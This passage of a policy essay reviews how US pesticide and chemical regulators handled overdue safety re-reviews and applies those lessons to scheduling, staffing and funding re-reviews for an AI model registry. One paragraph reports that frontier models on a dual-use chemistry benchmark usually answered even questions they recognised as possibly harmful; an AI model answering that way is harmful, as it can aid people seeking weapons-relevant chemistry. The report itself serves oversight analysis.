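If a maker missed the three-month deadline in phase two, the EPA could cancel its registration after 60 days of public comment, without a hearing. If it missed the deadline in phase three, the EPA had to cancel. Another company could keep an abandoned ingredient registered by acquiring the registration, committing to the studies and paying the fee. Makers of the same ingredient could share the cost of the research. Makers also paid fees towards the reviews and an annual fee to keep products on the register.

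Suppose a company had sales of $200,000 a year from an old fungicide and needed $2 million of new studies to keep selling it. The studies would cost as much as ten years of sales, so the company would probably stop selling it, whether or not it was safe.

### Why doubtful pesticides stayed on sale

The 1988 law was meant to complete reregistration by 1997. *Regulating Pesticides*, Hornstein's 1993 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (a federal body that studies how agencies work), found that it might take until 2002, 2004 or later. The report concluded that FIFRA had become "so overly proceduralized as to prevent EPA from doing its job".

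The worst problem was cancelling registrations. A registration stays in force until the EPA cancels it, and a maker that objected could demand a formal, trial-like hearing. These hearings had taken more than 1,000 days on average, so if the agency could run five at once, it would finish fewer than two a year. Makers could demand the same kind of hearing over much milder steps, such as restricting a product to trained users. The EPA had created Special Review as a faster process for the most worrying pesticides, but it also came to take years, sometimes more than a decade.

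The EPA could suspend a pesticide that posed an "imminent hazard", but except in an emergency the maker could ask for a hearing before the suspension began. The agency also had to start proceedings to cancel the product at the same time. An official who wanted to stop sales for a few months while checking alarming new evidence therefore had to commit the agency to years of litigation.

The 1988 law was strict with companies that didn't commit to providing data, but much more lenient with those that committed and then delivered late. The EPA could suspend a product whose maker had missed its deadline, but again the maker could request a hearing. Once the studies arrived, the agency had to restore the registration with no further penalty. A maker could therefore gain several years of sales by delaying research that might count against its product.

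All this gave the EPA a strong reason to bargain. A maker might accept a lower dose or an extra warning on the label within months, and the agency would avoid a hearing. Hornstein thought these negotiations were useful but too secretive, and proposed that the EPA announce them, keep a public record and allow 30 days for comments on the result. The report also recommended replacing the hearings with a simpler written process. It further proposed automatically suspending high-priority pesticides if important data were still missing by a set date for reasons within the maker's control.

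I find the diagnosis convincing on cancellation, but makers need some protection because a mistaken cancellation can destroy a business and leave farmers without a product they depend on. Congress accepted a small part of the argument in 1996, when it let the EPA order an emergency suspension for up to 90 days before starting to cancel a pesticide, but the formal hearings remain.

The agency sometimes found a way around them. In 2006 it decided that the insecticide carbofuran was ineligible for reregistration. It then revoked the legal limits for carbofuran residues in food, but this took effect only at the end of 2009, more than three years after its decision. Without a limit, any food containing the residue is illegal to sell, so farmers could no longer use carbofuran on food crops.

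### A stricter standard and a ten-year deadline

The 1996 changes were part of the Food Quality Protection Act, which also tightened the standard midway through the programme. For residues in food, the EPA now had to find a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result from aggregate exposure". Aggregate exposure is the total amount people take in from food, drinking water and use around the home. The EPA also has to consider the combined effect of pesticides that harm the body in the same way.

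Children got extra protection. Suppose the highest dose that has no effect on rats is 10 milligrams a day for each kilogram of body weight. Regulators usually divide this by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others:

10 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.1 milligrams

The 1996 law added another factor of 10 for children, unless reliable data showed that a different margin would be safe. The extra factor cuts the acceptable dose to 0.01 milligrams. If children were taking in 0.04 milligrams, the pesticide would pass the old test and fail the new one, even though the chemical and the evidence were the same.

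Congress gave the EPA ten years to reassess more than 9,700 residue limits against the new standard, starting with the riskiest. A third were due within three years and two-thirds within six. The agency nearly met the final deadline, reassessing 99 percent of the limits by August 2006. It recommended revoking about 3,200, changing 1,200 and leaving some 5,200 as they were.

The EPA came much closer to meeting this deadline than those of 1976 and 1997. The staged targets probably helped, because Congress and the public could see after three years whether the agency was on schedule. Environmental groups had also sued, and a court settlement covered part of the schedule. But some of the work was easy, since the EPA could revoke limits for uses that makers had already given up.

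### How the 613 cases ended

The EPA issued the last of its reregistration decisions in September 2008, just before a later deadline of 3 October. This was 20 years after the law that created the programme and 32 years after the original deadline. The EPA had decided 384 of the 613 cases, or 63 percent. Most of these ingredients were eligible to stay, often with new restrictions, but the agency could also reject some or all uses, as it did for carbofuran.

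The other 229 cases, or 37 percent, ended in cancellation before the EPA reached a decision. In most, the makers had dropped the ingredient, typically because they didn't want to pay for the studies or the fees. The agency generally had not found these ingredients harmful. Some may have been dangerous, and their makers may have preferred not to find out. Others were probably harmless products with small sales, like the fungicide in the example.

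So the 229 is a count of old approvals that nobody was willing to defend with modern evidence, not of dangerous pesticides that the review removed. The review also hurt farmers who grew minor crops, since a maker might support an ingredient for maize but not for a vegetable that few people plant. Congress later gave makers more time to supply data for these minor uses.

After the EPA decided on an ingredient, makers had eight months to supply data on each product containing it, with up to two more years in special cases, and the EPA had to approve new labels. Shoppers could therefore still find old labels on the shelf after the agency had decided to change them.

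### Every 15 years

The 1996 law also called for a standing programme, registration review, to prevent another backlog. In 2007 Congress made it compulsory to review each pesticide every 15 years, according to the National Law Review. Each review takes account of new science, new policies and changes in how people use the product. Reviews of pesticides registered before October 2007 were due by 1 October 2022.

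A few days before that deadline, EPA (2022) reported that it had drafted risk assessments for 685 of the 726 cases, or 94 percent. It had finished far fewer final decisions, and it pointed out that pesticides without a final decision could stay on the market. In December, Congress gave the agency four more years.

The following spring, EPA blamed the delay on urgent work on disinfectants during the COVID-19 pandemic, late data from manufacturers, a growing number of lawsuits and the complexity of the science. It also had to meet its duties under the Endangered Species Act, which can require a separate assessment of a pesticide's effects on rare animals and plants. Another 63 cases, for pesticides registered after 1 October 2007, had their own deadlines before October 2026, bringing the total to 789 cases.

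In April 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, counted final decisions for about 150 of the original 726 cases, or 21 percent after more than 18 years. Most of the decisions were for antimicrobial products. Even if the EPA had completed another hundred cases over the summer, about two-thirds of the round would have been unfinished at the deadline.

The count understates the programme's progress. The EPA often issues an interim decision, which can require safer labels immediately while work on endangered species continues. Most of the remaining 576 cases already have draft assessments, so they should take far less than the 72 years they would need at the past rate of eight a year.

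Some cases were simple, even late in the review cycle. On 28 September, three days before the deadline, the agency released its final decision on 4-CPA, a chemical that restricts root growth in sprouting mung beans. The agency found no risks from the registered products (Aidala, 2026, *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision*). 4-CPA has one narrow use, but it went through the same 15-year cycle as weedkillers that farmers spray across whole regions.

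### What Congress did about the missed deadline

Congress let the date pass. In September it approved a stopgap spending law that kept many expiring programmes going until 11 December. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) extends the EPA's power to charge fees for work on industrial chemicals, but not the pesticide deadline. An earlier draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), doesn't extend the deadline either.

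Agriculture committee leaders from both chambers then agreed on a farm bill, which they released on 6 December. The bill would give the EPA five more years, according to *Despite Key Victories, Farm Bill Deal Perpetuates a Broken Food System* (Fox, 2026), a statement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth. It would also give the Department of Agriculture more influence over the EPA's decisions and require more economic analysis before the EPA restricts a pesticide. The bill was not yet law on 7 December. Congress had until 11 December to pass it as part of a spending package, according to *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China* (Cameron, 2026).

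If the extension passes, the first 15-year cycle will have lasted 24 years, and even 15 would be far too long for an AI registry. The Center for Biological Diversity predicts that the agency will ask in 2031 for another five years. In a letter, the Center (2026) conceded that most ingredients would need some extension, but it objected to extending the deadline for every pesticide, including those that other countries have banned. A better law would set earlier deadlines for the most dangerous ingredients, as the 1996 law did for food residues.

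Lack of money is part of the problem. According to EPA's *FY25 PRIA Annual Report* (2026), the agency needs at least $166 million a year from Congress, as well as fees, to complete its reviews on time. It received about $138 million in fiscal year 2025, 17 percent less. EPA says fees from companies pay for about a third of the pesticide programme, including an average of $42 million a year to keep products registered. The law bars EPA from charging some of its other fees when Congress provides less than $166 million. This rule was meant to stop Congress from replacing public money with fees, but Congress has repeatedly had to waive it.

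A maker that ignored a deadline in the early phases of the 1988 programme could lose its product, but when the EPA misses its own deadline, the maker can keep selling. Automatic expiry would be unfair to a maker that had supplied everything on time, but without any consequence for delay, a maker with a doubtful product benefits from every extension.

A scheduled review can even become a reason to put off an urgent one. In April 2026 the Environmental Working Group, another campaign group, asked a federal court to make the EPA answer an earlier petition. EWG's *Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2026) alleges that the agency delayed for seven years by leaving the matter to registration review. That is one side's account, but the risk exists in any system that has both a fixed schedule and a way to raise new concerns, because officials can always say that the next regular review will deal with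 those concerns.

### The chemicals that nobody had to defend

The United States regulated industrial chemicals much less strictly than pesticides. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 put about 62,000 chemicals already in use on an official inventory and let them stay on the market without a safety review. Makers of new chemicals had to notify the EPA before starting production, but no one had to supply evidence about the old ones.

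The EPA could order a company to test an old chemical, but it generally had to show first that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it. That was hard to show without test results. In almost 40 years the agency required tests on only about 200 of the 62,000 old chemicals and restricted five. In 1989, after ten years of work, it tried to ban most uses of asbestos. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later, partly because the EPA had not shown that the ban was the least burdensome way to deal with the risk.

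Grandfathering also favours old chemicals over safer new ones. A company that invents a safer solvent has to get it through EPA review, while its competitor can keep selling an old one that no official has ever assessed. Pesticide law had a similar bias, but reregistration reduced it by holding old products to current standards.

Congress reformed TSCA in 2016. The EPA must now choose high-priority chemicals to evaluate, keep at least 20 of these evaluations under way and normally finish each within three years. It no longer has to prove that a restriction is the least burdensome option. It must also make an affirmative decision on each new chemical before the chemical goes on sale. In 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported.

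At 20 evaluations every three years, covering 62,000 chemicals would still take more than 9,000 years. Nobody intends to evaluate them all, since many are no longer in production and others are plainly harmless. But the reform depends heavily on officials choosing the right 20, and they have to rely on data that are poor because of grandfathering.

The EPA is also struggling to review new chemicals. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that the agency completed 135 reviews in fiscal year 2025, down from 165 the year before, and that the backlog grew by 19. The EPA's power to charge companies for work under TSCA expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*).

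Reregistration was a success by comparison. It was decades late, but every old ingredient either got a decision or left the market. The main difference was that pesticide makers had to act to keep their products on sale, whereas chemical makers could wait for the EPA to build a case against them.

### How an old label protects its maker

The consequences of an outdated approval became more serious in late June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Monsanto v. Durnell*. John Durnell, a Missouri man with a blood cancer, had won $1.25 million from a jury that found Monsanto should have warned users about the risks of its weedkiller Roundup. FIFRA bars states from imposing labelling requirements that differ from its own. The Court held that this rules out lawsuits over a missing warning on the label, as Hockenberry and colleagues explain.

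There is a reasonable case for the decision. If a jury in each state could demand its own warning, a maker might face 50 different standards for one label, and it can't add a health warning that the EPA rejects. Makers who supported the 1910 law similarly said that different state rules were expensive to follow. An expert agency is also better placed than a jury to judge a large body of evidence on cancer.

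Hockenberry and colleagues object that the legislators of 1947 expected registration to add to people's protection, with injured people still able to sue. They also argue that Congress has shown little willingness to shield the industry further. In January 2026 it dropped a provision that would have given pesticide makers a similar immunity, according to DTN (2026), an agricultural news service. The Court's ruling gave them much of that protection anyway, although claims that don't concern the label, such as those over a badly designed product, may survive.

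The argument for leaving warnings to the EPA is strongest when the agency has looked at the evidence recently. It last completed a full reassessment of glyphosate, the active ingredient at issue in Roundup, in 1993. It issued an interim decision in 2020, but a federal appeals court threw out the part on human health in 2022, and the agency withdrew the rest. In August 2026 the agency published a search of the scientific literature for a new health assessment (EPA, *Agriculture News and Alerts*, 2026). The review was still under way on 22 September, when the agency announced an agreement to work on it with the health department (EPA, 2026).

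The EPA has long held that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer, so a finished review might leave its label mostly unchanged. For another pesticide, new evidence might justify a warning. Until the agency requires or approves that warning, an injured user can't sue the maker for omitting it, so the maker has less reason to ask for it. Makers must report evidence of harm to the EPA, but a report doesn't change the label by itself.

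Before *Durnell*, lawsuits gave makers some reason to keep up with the science between reviews. Now more depends on the EPA's timetable, and when the agency is late, the harm falls on users who were never warned. Congress could restore some of the incentive by protecting a label from such lawsuits only for a set period after the last completed review. It would need an exception for makers that had supplied their data on time, so that they didn't lose protection because of the agency's delays.

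## What re-review schedule could an AI registry sustain?

The EPA has 15 years to review each pesticide and still misses its deadlines. An AI registry would have to work much faster. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, the company would release about 60 models during a two-year review cycle and two or three during a 30-day review.

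But some of these releases change very little. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, one point above Gemini 4 Carbon, and did each task faster and about 17 percent more cheaply. A full review of both models would mostly have repeated the same work.

### What should start a review

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Slow changes that nobody had to report, such as better public scaffolding | Anything urgent between dates |
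| A change in the model | Updates that the developer makes deliberately | Outsiders' changes, and abilities the model had all along |
| An incident | Failures in real use that no test predicted | Dangers that haven't caused visible trouble yet |
| A new testing method | Abilities that earlier tests missed, in every listed model | Dangers that the new test doesn't measure |
| A discovery about a similar model | Weaknesses that several models share | Weaknesses peculiar to one model, and those that rivals keep to themselves |

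A new test can let a registry check every model on its list with little effort. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale built it with the US testing centre CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale ran the test on roughly 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as having a possible harmful use.

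A registry could have added these results to 30 entries even though no developer had changed anything. Officials would then have had to decide which results justified a full review. If ten models each needed a 30-day review, a single team would be busy for most of a year.

Discoveries by outsiders are harder to handle fairly. According to *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), officials relied on verbal evidence and produced no expert evaluation when the government restricted Fable 5 in June. Fable later returned with guardrails that pass more requests to weaker models.

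A registry could set the steps for handling a reported weakness in advance. Whoever reports the weakness would submit the exact method, and officials would try to reproduce the result within, say, five days. They would also try the method on similar models, including any made by the company that reported it. This would reveal shared weaknesses and discourage companies from filing complaints just to delay a rival.

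Fixed review dates are most useful for models that have stopped changing, because their developers have nothing to report and testers have moved on to newer systems, but people may still be using them. The right interval depends on the speed of development. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports one group's finding that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year. At that speed, an annual review would cover as much progress as the company would have made in two years at last year's pace.

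### How many teams would it take?

The number of review teams a registry needs is roughly:

teams = (new entries a year + listed entries ÷ years between reviews) × days per review ÷ 365

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a registry lists 200 models, adds 80 a year and reviews each one every two years, and that a review takes 30 days. Officials would have to do 80 first reviews and 100 repeat reviews a year, which would take about 15 teams (180 × 30 ÷ 365).

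This assumes that each team starts a new review the day after it finishes the last. If a review takes 30 working days and a team works 220 days a year, the registry needs about 25 teams. But a list of 200 models is long for now. Epoch AI's middle projection doesn't reach that many models above 10^26 operations until around 2030.

Using the simpler formula, changes to the list or the interval have these effects:

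| Scenario | Full reviews a year | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| 200 models, every two years | 180 | 15 |
| 400 models, every two years | 280 | 23 |
| 200 models, every year | 280 | 23 |
| 200 models, every six months | 480 | 39 |
| 200 models, every three months | 880 | 72 |

Doubling the list would add eight teams rather than 15, because the number of new entries each year would stay the same. But if no models leave, 80 additions a year would grow the list from 200 to 600 in five years, and the registry would need 31 teams. To hold the list at 200, models would have to leave after an average of two and a half years.

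Reviewing models by family, as McKernon and colleagues proposed for registration, saves much more. Suppose the 200 models belong to 40 families, and 16 of the 80 new models each start a new one. Officials fully review one model from each family and give the other 64 new models a three-day set of automated tests. The work comes to:

(16 + 40 ÷ 2) × 30 + 64 × 3 = 1,272 team-days a year

That takes three and a half teams. Reviewing every family once a year and allowing for ten extra reviews after incidents or discoveries would take six teams.

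Officials could review the wrong member of the family. The strongest model may have good safeguards, while a slightly weaker one has poor safeguards or public weights. Officials should therefore fully review the model that looks most dangerous and any other version that does unexpectedly well in the short tests.

### What existing testing bodies could afford

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That puts the British budget at around $80 million. If a review team had five specialists, each costing $400,000 a year including computing and overheads, it would cost $2 million a year. The American budget would then pay for five teams and the British one for about 40.

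The 15-team schedule would cost $30 million, three times CAISSI's budget. The six-team schedule would cost $12 million, still slightly more than that budget. Neither body could spend its whole budget on reviews, because both also develop new tests.

Congress may give the centre more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to authorise $20 million a year for it. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre can hire, so the centre could be unable to staff more teams even if it had the money.

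A schedule also needs a stable institution. ABC News found that CAISI has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its reports on models. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. If the centre keeps its results secret, a hospital can't use them to choose a model, and state regulators may have to repeat the tests.

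### Amodei's waiting period

Reviewers also need time before a new model helps to build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, outlines a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Developers would then have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

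A 30-day review would fit into this period and leave at least a month to correct any problems. It wouldn't fit into Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes this wait partly to competition and pressure from investors. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) explains that Anthropic's version lets the new model work on safety and security during the wait. Reviewers could therefore use the model to help test itself, though they would need to check its work.

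The wait would slow AI progress only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

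Lifland assumes the wait applies to every improvement, however small. Under Amodei's wording, a developer might avoid the wait by making a series of small improvements, unless the law counted the total gain since the last review.

These forecasts are a good reason to doubt that the wait alone would give safety researchers enough time. They matter less for a registry, because 60 days is long enough for a review even if it hardly delays superintelligence.

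### If the review is late

How a registry should treat an overdue entry depends on whether listing mainly imposes duties or grants permission to sell. If it mainly imposes duties, letting the entry expire would free the developer from them, so the developer would benefit from a late review. The duties should continue until officials decide to remove the model. If listing grants permission to sell, expiry would take the product away from its users, perhaps only because officials were busy.

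By default under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a licence for a continuing activity stays in force until the agency decides on its renewal, provided the holder applied on time and in full. This is fair to the holder, but it doesn't make the agency decide quickly, and the experience of pesticide makers shows that a slow review can benefit the holder.

An AI registry could treat delay by the developer differently from delay by officials. Suppose Alder's model, Heron, is due for review in March. If Alder has supplied everything but officials haven't finished the review, Heron stays on sale and the registry marks its review as overdue in the public entry. If Alder has withheld its test results, it first can't release updates that add capabilities, and after 60 days it can't take new customers either. Existing customers get longer to switch, because some, such as hospitals, may depend on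 the model.

An overdue review also does more harm if the previous review protects the developer from lawsuits, as an approved pesticide label now can. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI law shouldn't shield a company from liability. Under that rule, Alder would still have a reason to fix a known danger while it waited for officials.

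### Who pays, and who has to prove what

With a team that costs $2 million a year, a 30-day review costs about $164,000, just over 0.1 percent of the $139 million cost of a 10^26-operation training run in the SB 1047 example. Large developers could easily pay a fee that covers the review. The same fee would be 12 percent of the roughly $1.4 million Birch spent training Finch, so fees should depend on a company's size.

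New York already divides the cost of its register among the companies on it. A shared fund would also work for reviews, provided that developers couldn't choose their own reviewers. But if ten companies paid equal shares, officials would know that losing one would cut their budget by a tenth. Some public money would make them less dependent on the companies.

The burden of proof matters more than the fee. If officials had to prove a model dangerous before they could order a test, they would have the same trouble the EPA had with old industrial chemicals. But Alder could never finish the job if it had to prove Heron safe in every use, much as no seller in New Zealand won full approval for a recreational drug.

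A narrower burden of proof on each side would work better. Alder would have to show that it had run the registry's tests on the version now on sale, with the best available scaffolding, and that the scores were within the limits from the last review. Officials who wanted to restrict Heron would need a result that someone else could reproduce. They could restrict it for 30 days on plausible evidence, but would need stronger evidence to extend the restriction.

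Amodei would let the government block both releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. That is probably true of close cases, and it makes the burden of proof important, since that determines who wins when the evidence is unclear.

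### Models whose weights are public

If Alder had published Heron's weights, officials couldn't recall them, so others would have to act on the findings of a later review. Officials could tell software companies which flaws Heron finds and ask the main download sites to remove it. They could also require firms that sell services built on Heron to add safeguards.

These steps are weaker than a recall, so officials should do their most careful review before publication. Spending 90 days instead of 30 on each of ten such models a year would require fewer than two extra teams. After publication, fixed re-review dates matter more because the developer may have nothing to report.

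### When can a model leave?

*'3x the speed and 60% of the cost'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google replaced Gemini 4 Argon with Neon in its Gemini app in November. A registry meant to list the leading models could then drop Argon, but one meant to control dangerous models would need evidence that Argon itself had become less dangerous before dropping it.

Suppose a model belongs on the registry if it completes at least 60 percent of a hacking test. Heron completes 85 percent when Alder registers it. Two years later, Heron should stay on the registry because it still scores 85 percent, even though 20 newer models score above 90. If software companies then fix most of the flaws that Heron can exploit, and it completes only 30 percent of a test based on current software, officials could remove it, as long as it is also below the limits for other dangers, such as biological weapons.

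Withdrawing a model from sale isn't enough either, because someone could still steal the weights. Officials could move a retired model to an inactive list, where the developer's only duty would be to keep the weights secure or prove that it had deleted them. Inactive models would need no repeat reviews, which would help a lot to keep the active list manageable.

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act lets a developer ask the European Commission to reassess a model that the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk. The developer must wait at least six months after the designation and give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since. The Commission may then reassess the model using the criteria in Annex XIII. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

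The requirement for new reasons sensibly stops a developer from repeating an argument it has already lost, but the article sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. Because the Act's standard rises as the most advanced models improve, a developer could also argue that newer models have overtaken its own. The Commission should accept that argument only if the model has also become less dangerous.

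### Does repeated review delay the benefits?

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues against requiring approval for AI models before release by comparing them with beta blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure. The FDA first approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. People blame officials when a drug harms someone but rarely when patients die waiting for one, so officials have a reason to be too cautious.

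The essay argues that delay could be even worse for AI, because a model may last only 10 to 15 months and can be useful in almost every industry. Large companies can survive a long review, but start-ups may not.

This is a strong argument against a full review before every release. Thirty days is 7 to 10 percent of the life of such a model, and delaying Neon would have kept a faster, cheaper product from customers for very little gain in safety. A three-day test would take about 1 percent or less. The argument is much weaker against re-review, because a listed model normally stays on sale while officials test it. With old pesticides, the usual mistake was to leave doubtful products on the market for decades.

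According to the essay, a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration. That includes years of laboratory work and trials as well as the time officials take.

The objection that repeated review turns a registry into a licence is harder to answer. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments plus a licence that depends at least partly on them. A registry that can stop sales after a failed review fits that definition. Officials could also keep reopening the entry of a company they disliked.

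Londoño opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but thinks the White House's informal process may be worse, because a system set up by Congress would at least have public reasons, a right of appeal and legal limits. Congress could require a licence only for models above a capability limit and let the others just file their details. It could also list the events that allow officials to reopen an entry, and make any temporary restriction expire unless they justify it in writing. Even the essay against an "FDA for AI" accepts "rapid response to concrete threats", and a 30-day review after a reproducible discovery is close to that.
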